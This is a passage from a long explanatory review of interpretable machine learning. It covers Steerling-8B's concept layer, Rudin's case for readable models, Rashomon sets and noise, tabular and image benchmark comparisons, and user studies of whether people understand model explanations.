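This figure can mislead because it counts named and unnamed concepts together and ignores the signs of their contributions. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the concept share is 90%, even though the remainder accounts for half of the final score of 2.

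Steerling-8B has about three unnamed concepts for every named one. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines the unnamed concepts and identifies one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages, and others for typing errors and broken characters. People named these concepts after training, so the names are post-hoc interpretations. A single prediction can use up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, which is a lot for a reader to check.

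The named concepts can also carry information beyond their labels. Guide Labs recognised that the next-token objective could cause this, so early in training it mostly replaced Steerling's own estimates of the concepts with the correct labels. It phased this out in the last stage of training, because no labels are available when people use the model. A separate penalty discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but it detects only linear relationships.

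The other two kinds of tracing are weaker than the announcement suggests. Steerling uses Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, to show which input tokens mattered. Its training makes the method more suitable because the model learns what a missing token means. Steerling traces an output to training data by retrieving passages that resemble it, but Guide Labs states that this does not show which passages caused the output.

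### Whether the concepts control the output

Soon after the release, a contributor to the GreaterWrong discussion *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. One way to check is to strengthen a concept inside the model and see whether the text it writes changes.

Guide Labs tried strengthening 72 random concepts, and a language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and, separately, for quality. After the main training run, strengthening a concept gave average scores of 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 when the prompt asked for the concept. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers associate this failure with rarer concepts.

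They then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The combined score was 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 from prompting the earlier version. So the concepts affect the output, which answers the strongest form of the objection. But a model that has learned to write about risk when someone strengthens "Risk and Danger" might still use that concept for something else in ordinary predictions.

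Guide Labs released software for using the model, so outsiders can run their own tests. It did not release the training code, which makes the training harder to repeat.

### Steerling against ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size on seven tests. The table shows the average and two of the tests, MMLU (general and professional knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

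| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

The six ordinary models average 57.8%, about six percentage points more than Steerling. Their training used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the concept layer may not be the main reason for the gap. Most of their scores also come from their developers' reports, and testing conditions may have differed.

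A fairer test trains the same model with and without the concept layer. Guide Labs did this with small models and concluded that the layer makes a model slightly worse, by an amount that does not grow with scale. The layer's share of the model does shrink with scale, from about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters to 4% of Steerling. But the largest models in this experiment used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation, so the conclusion for larger models is an extrapolation.

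Steerling is still far from the frontier. It scores almost 16 percentage points below OLMo 2 7B, a small open model from 2024, and such models are far less capable than systems like GPT-6 Astra. In its June 2026 report, Guide Labs argues from its scaling results that a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible, but it has not built one.

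## How much accuracy a comprehensible model costs

Most of the ordinary language models compared with Steerling-8B had more training, so the gap between them reflects more than just the effect of its concept layer. Many estimates of how much accuracy a model loses by being readable have the same weakness, because the models they compare differ in other ways too.

### A chart without data

The trade-off claim is about how many errors the best readable model anyone can train for a task makes on new cases, compared with the best model of any kind. A weak version, which few researchers would deny, is that the readable model makes more errors on some tasks. The strong version is that accuracy falls on every task as models become easier to read.

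The strong version is usually illustrated with a chart that slopes down from accurate, opaque models to readable, inaccurate ones. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published the chart in the announcement of its explainable AI programme. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped to develop CORELS and GOSDT, reproduces the chart and calls it fictional. No experiment produced it, and neither axis has a scale. Rudin also doubts that a fair comparison would give such a curve. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a neural network from 2018 would measure three decades of progress as well as the difference in readability.

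A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), drew a similar chart with an extra region where explanation methods might improve the trade-off, but warned that complex models are not inherently more accurate. The missing scale is hard to supply because, as *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) points out, interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. There is therefore no agreed unit for how much interpretability is gained by giving up a percentage point of accuracy.

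The claim is older than the chart. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, disagreed. On one data set his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley. She thinks Breiman judged all trees by CART, which doesn't search for the best tree, and probably considered few models simple other than linear models and CART trees.

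### What a restriction gives up

There is a simple argument that readability must cost something. Suppose one search allows rule lists of up to 20 rules and another allows only four. Every list of four rules is also open to the first search, so its best list cannot fit the past applicants any worse. If F₁ is a class of readable models and F₂ is a larger class that contains it, then:

lowest training error in F₂ ≤ lowest training error in F₁

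In the first section's example, the long list misjudged 11% of past applicants and the short one 12%.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the training records. Some of the 16 extra rules may reflect coincidences in those records that won't recur. The long list might then misjudge 14% of new applicants and the short one 13%. The larger class still contains a model that is at least as good for new applicants as any short list, but the lender can't be sure of finding it. Past records give only an estimate of each model's error on new cases, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that looks good by luck.

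A standard bound puts a number on this, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, build on it. With N candidate models and n records, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that every candidate's error on new cases lies within this margin of its training error:

margin = √((ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n)

With 1,000 records and ε = 0.05, the margin is 7.3 percentage points for a class of 1,000 models and 15.0 points for a class of 10¹⁸ models. With 100,000 records, the margins shrink to 0.7 and 1.5 points. These are worst cases, and large classes often do much better in practice. But the formula shows why restricting the class is most likely to be worthwhile when data are scarce.

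Restricting the search makes a model fit the data less closely but also reduces overfitting, as it did when Tu and Fan limited the depth of their trees. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin's 2018 paper argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The argument has five premises.

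One argument is that a model can be comprehensible without losing accuracy. Rudin reports that when the inputs are meaningful on their own, such as a count of late payments, and the data are well prepared, complex classifiers often perform no better than logistic regression or rule lists. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York's power grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but being able to read the results helped her team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

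Rudin's second premise is that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful, since an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, an applicant can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%. Even when two models give the same answers, they may base them on different facts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in these data. Her premise is a little too strong as she states it, because an explanation of one refusal can omit most of the model and still be right about that refusal, although the applicant would need some way to check.

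Third, an explanation may omit so much that it is useless. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that affected an image network's output. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

The last two premises concern the people who use the model. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious may want to adjust the COMPAS risk score, but without seeing the formula, the judge may not know that it does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

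Rudin suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

COMPAS is an awkward example for this argument, because it is a black box only because it is secret. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, people could interpret it if the company published it. The points about judges and typing errors therefore count mainly against secrecy and long questionnaires, and a published neural network with three inputs would avoid most of these problems. The argument against complexity depends much more on the first premise. If a readable model is equally accurate, even a modest benefit from transparency is enough to justify choosing it, but if it is less accurate, the considerations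 in the other four premises have to outweigh the additional errors.

### When many models are nearly as good

Semenova, Rudin and Parr try to explain the first premise, which is an observation. They start from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, as happens with many data sets. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The two COMPAS rule lists that made opposite predictions for some 24-year-olds are an example of the effect.

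The Rashomon set collects these models:

Rashomon set = every f in F for which L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

F is the class of models under consideration, L̂(f) is a model's error on the training records, and f̂ is the model with the lowest such error. The analyst chooses θ (theta), the margin by which a model's error may exceed that of f̂. If the lender's 20-rule list is the best available, with an error of 11%, and θ is 0.01, then the four-rule list, with an error of 12%, just qualifies for the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

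The larger the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Suppose F has 100,000 models, of which 1,000 (1%) are in the Rashomon set and 526 are simple, and that the simple models are scattered through F as if drawn at random. The chance that all 526 fall outside the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so the lender knows before searching that a simple model nearly as good as the best almost certainly exists. If the set had 100 models instead of 1,000, the chance that it contained at least one simple model would drop to about 41%.

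In practice, simple models aren't a random sample, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call this version artificial. Their more general theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and models close together must have similar errors. Suppose the errors of two models differ by no more than the distance between them, and some complex model is 0.005 worse than the best. A simple model within 0.005 of that complex model is then at most 0.01 worse than the best, so it belongs to the set when θ is 0.01.

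Whether the first condition holds depends on the task. A short tree can closely approximate many smooth risk curves for loan applications. With raw photographs, many neural networks may perform equally well, yet no short rule list on pixels may come close to any of them. A large Rashomon set therefore helps readability only if it overlaps with the class of readable models.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and that nobody can observe the set of models that are good on all future cases. They suggest comparing different standard methods instead, because in their experiments these performed about equally well on data sets with large Rashomon sets. An analyst can run several such methods quickly and, if the results are close, has reason to start the slower search for a readable model. Close results are only a hint, and they can mislead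 if all the methods share the same weakness.

### Why noise helps the simpler model

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets common in lending, medicine and criminal justice to noise in the outcomes. For example, two loan applicants with identical records may have different outcomes because one later loses a job, which no model can predict from the application.

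Suppose that chance flips 20% of the outcomes at random. A model that would otherwise be wrong in 10% of cases is now wrong in 26%:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

A simpler model's error has risen from 14% to 28.4%, while the best model's has risen from 10% to 26%, so the gap between them has narrowed from 4 points to 2.4. With θ at 0.03, the simpler model was outside the Rashomon set before and is inside it now.

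Noise also affects what analysts do, and the argument of Semenova, Chen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Noisy outcomes make each model's measured error vary more from one sample of records to another. For the first model above, the variance of the error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. The training error then becomes a poorer guide to the error on new cases.
3. An analyst who tests candidates on held-out records notices this and restricts the search, for example to shallower trees.
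4. In the smaller class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one, which makes it easier to find an even simpler model among them.

They prove the first step for several kinds of noise. They prove the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions, and also observed it on 19 data sets. When they added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.

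The fourth step compares models only with the best model in the simpler class, which could still be less accurate than a black box. The comparison with the black box comes in the third step, where the analyst finds that the simpler class does at least as well on held-out records. If the complex class does better on those records, the analyst does not go on to the fourth step.

By 2025 Rudin had explicitly tied the claim to noise, writing that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. With images and language, the input almost determines the answer. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, for example, so a more complex model can improve accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) contrasts noisy problems with the extreme case, where a complicated function determines every label without any noise.

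### Tables of data in the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks

Readable models should do best on tabular data, which has one row for each person and one column for each fact. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 real data sets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with a yes-or-no answer. They tuned each method on each data set with up to 50 trials, and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six.

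When predicting numbers, Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. Linear models were near the bottom, so a study that uses one to represent all readable models will exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. On yes-or-no questions, EBMs had only a slight lead, and the other methods' results overlapped heavily, except for those of naive Bayes, a simple probability model that did badly. One would expect such overlap from large Rashomon sets. Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes, but they cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

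For years, boosted trees were the strongest black boxes on such data, and additive models came close to their accuracy or, as in the pneumonia study, slightly exceeded it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the data set is small. Single trees lose more accuracy. On the California housing data, for example, one small tree trailed XGBoost by two percentage points. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes similar results for 16 classification tasks in drug research, where collections of trees were more accurate than single trees and decision lists, but the loss of accuracy from using a readable model was limited.

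The black boxes that a comprehensible model has to match have since improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tasks that nobody would use a table for. It tested most methods with their default settings and 200 random ones, then combined each method's best models into an ensemble. The EBM was included, but the main findings concern black boxes. Deep networks had caught up with boosted trees or overtaken them, and tabular foundation models did best on small data sets. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many other tables. It reads the lender's past records as part of its input, so it can predict the outcome for a new applicant without further training.

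*TabAbax* (2026), a report on a model of this kind, gives the TabArena standings of October 2026, when there were 99 methods:

| Method | Type | Rank | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Foundation model | 6 | 1,781 | 6.6% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 14 | 1,577 | 13.0% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 25 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 36 | 1,359 | 17.8% |

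Elo is the rating system from chess, and a default random forest has 1,000 points here. A lead of 370 points means that TabFM should beat LightGBM on about 89% of data sets, but it doesn't show by how much. Improvability measures how far a method is behind the best one on each data set. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over all data sets. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.90 and the error is the distance from 1, an improvability of 17.1% would mean that the best method reaches about 0.917.

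These results weaken the claim in Rudin's 2025 essay that complex neural networks have not noticeably improved results on many noisy problems because they can't. They also mean that older comparisons in which an additive model matched boosted trees in accuracy no longer show that it matches the best available black box.

It is less clear how much this matters for predicting loan defaults or reoffending. The developers of TabAbax filtered its training data to remove tasks that were too hard to predict, and they acknowledge that it may therefore do worse on noisy real data with weak signals, where the Rashomon argument is strongest. The gain in AUC, which averaged 0.017 over 51 varied tasks, could be much smaller for a lender whose applicants default mostly because of misfortunes after they borrow.

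### Images and text

No short rule list comes close to the accuracy of a neural network on photographs or free text, so for those inputs the comparison is between ordinary networks and networks that explain part of their work. The table collects results from earlier sections, with the accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Design | Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hybrid models* | | | | |
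| Concept bottleneck, joint training | 200 bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| Concept bottleneck, independent training | 200 bird species | 76.0% | 82.5% | 6.5 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-34) | 200 bird species | 79.2% | 82.3% | 3.1 |
| ProtoQuant (ConvNeXt-Tiny) | 200 bird species | 87.6% | 88.4% | 0.8 |
| Steerling-8B | Seven language tests | 51.6% | 57.8% | 6.2 |
| *Explanation-producing models* | | | | |
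| B-cos ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 76.1% | 0.2 |
| B-cos vision transformer, tiny | ImageNet | 60.0% | 70.3% | 10.3 |
| B-cos BERT | Film reviews | 89.9% | 94.1% | 4.2 |
| REAL-X (selected pixels) | Handwritten digits | 93.8% | 97.8% | 4.0 |
| Explain with attention, then predict | Sentence pairs | 81.7% | 84.0% | 2.3 |

Most of the gaps are below five points, and the smallest are within the range that different training recipes can produce. The Steerling row is the least reliable because of the difference in training.

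These small accuracy gaps don't show that Rudin's first premise holds for images, because nobody can work through a B-cos network by hand and ProtoQuant's judgments of likeness come from an ordinary image network. For the two concept bottlenecks, the gap is larger when the answer depends more on the explanation. Independent training, which doesn't reward leakage, has a gap more than twice as large as joint training.

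### The case for explaining an accurate black box

If the only accurate model is opaque, a hospital can use it with a post-hoc explanation, use it with no explanation, or accept more mistakes. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend the first option in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They agree that these explanations only approximate what the model does, but argue that they still have value.

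Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors' own explanations often don't match the mental process that produced a diagnosis, yet patients and colleagues still rely on them. Science also makes progress with idealised models that are literally false. A simplified account of a black box could likewise help a doctor predict how the output would change if a test result were different. Their main evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's output came with a saliency map than without one. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend giving doctors other grounds for trust, such as the system's reliability record, training data and known weaknesses.

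They also report evidence against their view. Post-hoc methods have generated reassuring explanations for untrained networks, and in some studies explanations made people more inclined to accept wrong outputs. They therefore conclude only that post-hoc explanations help under some conditions and that hospitals need other safeguards as well.

The comparison with human doctors is weaker than it looks, because a hospital can question a doctor, who can reconsider, whereas LIME produces its weighted sum whether or not anything is wrong. The lung experiment also did not test the choice that Rudin cares about, because it compared a black box with and without explanations and included no readable model. It does show that an explanation can be useful without replicating the black box's calculation, which is easy to overlook given her second and third premises.

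The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Rudin would forbid a black box only where an equally accurate readable model exists. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but accepts that some may exist. Reading chest X-rays is a plausible candidate. If a readable model were wrong about one more patient in every hundred than a black box, a hospital that reads 10,000 X-rays a year would make 100 more mistakes, and the affected patients could fairly object that they were not consulted about using the less accurate model.

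According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), more complex models can be expected to outperform simpler ones when the relationship between input and answer is complex, the data cover a wide range of values, and there are enough data to train a complex model. Large collections of images and text meet all three conditions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* adds that decision trees perform worse than more complex models when inputs are poorly defined, because each question in a tree can use only one input.

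### Costs in computation, labels and expert time

Making a model comprehensible can require extra computation as well as reduce accuracy, and these drawbacks affect different models. Searching for a short model is computationally hard. Billa and colleagues use the term "interpretability tax" because methods that look for the sparsest model took significantly longer to train. A lender using a rule list or tree needs this extra computation only once, during training, and the finished model takes almost no computation to run. Weight-sparse transformers need extra computation for as long as anyone uses them. Post-hoc methods usually require less computation than constrained models, which is one reason they are popular.

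Rule lists, trees and additive models need no labels besides the outcomes. Concept bottleneck models may need millions of additional labels, though another AI system can supply them, and networks that explain themselves in words usually need people to write example explanations. Most of the extra labeling is therefore for image and text models.

Expert time is harder to measure. A field expert has to decide what would make a model readable for its users and turn raw records into meaningful facts. Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts with the necessary training, and that a black box is much less work when the data are clean and complete. She argues that for high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst. A black box with a post-hoc explanation still takes some analyst time, because when a prediction looks wrong, the analyst has to check two models instead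 of one.

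## Whether people understand the explanations

A search can minimise the number of rules in a model because a computer can count them, but it can't measure whether a loan officer understands them. The number of rules does have some connection with understanding. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models usually considered readable, and how small changes in the input would affect those outputs. People made more mistakes as the number of operations grew.

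Counting a model's parts ignores what they mean. "Debts above 40% of income" and "component 3 above 0.4" each add λ to the objective, but a loan officer can use only the first. Giving people a task is more informative. They can predict the model's output (a test of simulatability), look for its errors, or make decisions with and without its help. A model that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

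### Apartment prices with and without the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some people the model used all eight facts, and for others it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Half of each group could see the model's weights. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same rounded prediction, so these four groups differed mainly in what they saw of the model. A fifth group had no model.

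For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of a model that used only two facts ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) were the best at guessing its predictions. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than were the estimates of people given a model that used eight facts and hid its weights. On typical apartments, both groups would have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

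The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

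weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,300,000 and settles on $1,100,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to predictions from the two-fact model with visible weights and the eight-fact model with hidden ones. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

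Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when they were not warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were. Information overload would also explain why, in the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating typical prices.

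A lender could apply these results by having officers record their own judgement first and by flagging unusual applications. The results may not carry over to every additive model, because a linear model is the simplest kind, with a straight line for each fact. The curves of an Explainable Boosting Machine take longer to read, but a term for bedrooms and bathrooms together might have prevented the mistake.

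### Predicting outputs at work

People who know the field might get more from a readable model. For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group used models that predicted whether a Portuguese pupil would fail, and the real estate group used models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

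Each person worked with one black box and one readable model. The black box was a random forest, shown alone or with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a prediction. The readable model was a decision tree or a linear model. People predicted the model's output for one case, named the fact most important to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

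Neither task showed a significant difference between black boxes and readable models as groups. People rated the readable models as more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the fact in its first question as the most important, although the instructions included a ranking that put a different fact first.

This ranking makes the comparison less striking. It showed everyone which facts mattered most to the model overall, so even the people with an otherwise unexplained black box had an explanation. It also contained the answer to the second task. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this task confused some people, who named the fact that mattered most in the case in front of them rather than overall. Nobody did either task more than once per model. The study is decent evidence that a tree diagram adds little to a simple ranking for someone who has about ten minutes, but much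 weaker evidence that people can understand a random forest as well as a short tree.

### Accepting wrong answers

Visual explanations can be easier to look at than a formula, but people may find them convincing even when the model's answer is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with 950 people. They studied two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small areas of the picture; and Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that highlights areas on a heatmap.

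In one task, people saw a prediction of a bird's species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions with explanations and tried to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The last column covers only pictures that the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

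| Method | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Picked the right answer from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong answers with every method. Grad-CAM did best in the last column, but when the model was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the right species only 26.4% of the time. So the built-in explanations had no consistent advantage over Grad-CAM, the post-hoc method.

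ProtoTree's poor results probably come from the comparisons inside its tree rather than from the tree itself. On a simple example, people answered 86.5% of questions about a decision tree correctly. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores. Hoffmann and colleagues had warned of this mismatch.

People's opinions of the explanations were more favourable than their results. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered the rating to 3.5 when they learned their scores. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as naming birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. Those margins are larger than most of the accuracy gaps in the previous section, but they had just struggled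 to use the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The study has no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by species, which many prototype networks do not do when they classify a picture. Some people might have noticed a weak match if they had seen the scores. But a full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with heatmaps, scores and weights, and ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes. Kim and colleagues simplified both after ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelmed people in trial runs.

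### Deciding with named concepts

Concept bottlenecks give each concept a name, so people don't have to judge likeness. In the original experiments, the corrections came from recorded labels, but people using the model have to notice the errors themselves.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept explanations with 12 dermatology professionals, who diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other people, who played blackjack. The blackjack players made better moves when they could see the concepts, but letting them change the concepts as well did not improve their moves significantly further. The changes people made usually made the concepts more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's answers, except those of a deliberately weakened blackjack model.

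The dermatology professionals agreed with the model's first answer on 65.6% of the images where they changed a concept and on 81.8% of the others. The model was right on 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues suggest that corrections helped people trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted. People may also have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the answer. With only 13 people in each blackjack group and 12 professionals altogether, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

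Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger experiments with 705 people in total. One group of participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten cases with one of four kinds of help, and the model was right on eight of the ten. The table shows how often people were right:

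| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help improved people's decisions, with no significant difference between them. But when the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. With sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, although their lead over the answer-only group could be due to chance.

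About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just enough for a statistically significant lead over the answer-only group. This comparison is less reliable than the others because it excludes less active people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, since excluding the same kind of people made no difference with emails.

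The people who did make changes mostly made sensible ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. For emails, where it is harder to say whether a message conveys time pressure, the figures were 22% and 9%. The sparrow task was unusually favourable because it had only six concepts and two species, and the researchers had checked that every concept was clearly visible. The original bird model has 112 concepts, so people would have much more to check.

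People who used the corrections made the most accurate decisions about sparrows. The model was wrong in a fifth of the cases, and these people gave lower ratings to the statement that the system could do better than a novice. Measuring trust alone would therefore have made the corrections look harmful.

### Readable for whom

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that calling a model interpretable always assumes a reader. Researchers tend to assume one with technical training and knowledge of the field. Transparency gives that reader something to reason about, but the reader still has to supply the reasoning and the background knowledge. One of their examples is the mistake about the first question in a tree, which people made even though they could see the whole tree.

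Barbiero and colleagues formally define interpretability relative to a particular person. That person can run the model and translate its answer into everyday terms, or translate the inputs into everyday terms and reason from them. The model is interpretable to that person if both methods always give the same answer, and partly interpretable if they do so only for some inputs.

Suppose a loan officer reads "debts above 40% of income" as monthly repayments compared with monthly pay, while the rule list compares total debt with yearly income. The invented applicant with three late payments owes 45% of a year's income but repays only 10% of each month's pay. The officer would expect an approval, but the list's output is a refusal. The list isn't interpretable to that officer in this case, even though the officer can read every word of it. A test in which people predict a model's output checks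 for such mismatches in a sample of cases.

A post-hoc explanation can take whatever form suits its audience, whereas a built-in one takes the form of the model. Sokol and Vogt point out that a program can also derive simpler explanations from a readable model. For example, it can compare two neighbouring leaves of a tree to show an applicant which change would have led to a different decision. The program runs after training, but its explanation is true of the model because it uses the model's own structure. The bank can then give its auditor the whole tree and the applicant one sentence about late payments.

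### Checking by someone qualified

Applicants who cannot read a model may still benefit if somebody else can, and Sokol and Vogt accept that engineers and experts in the field can scrutinize a transparent model. In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from their model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this analysis would have been harder with a black box. Caruana and colleagues similarly found the asthma error in their pneumonia model by looking at its graphs.

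This is compatible with the finding that visible weights made participants worse at correcting errors. The participants were pricing one apartment at a time, while the researchers were looking for faults in the model itself. A lender might therefore give an auditor the full rule list before using the model, and give its loan officers a simpler display.

The evidence for expert checking comes from such cases rather than from controlled comparisons. Most people in the *HIVE* and public-policy studies spent only a few minutes on the task, and the dermatology professionals were diagnosing skin conditions rather than auditing a model. A much better test would give qualified auditors several days to find faults planted in readable models and in black boxes.

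Experts also need access to the model to check it, and in a hybrid they can inspect only the readable part. An ornithologist can check in advance how much "striped chest" counts towards each species of sparrow, but has to look at the network's results on photographs to find out whether it recognises a striped chest.
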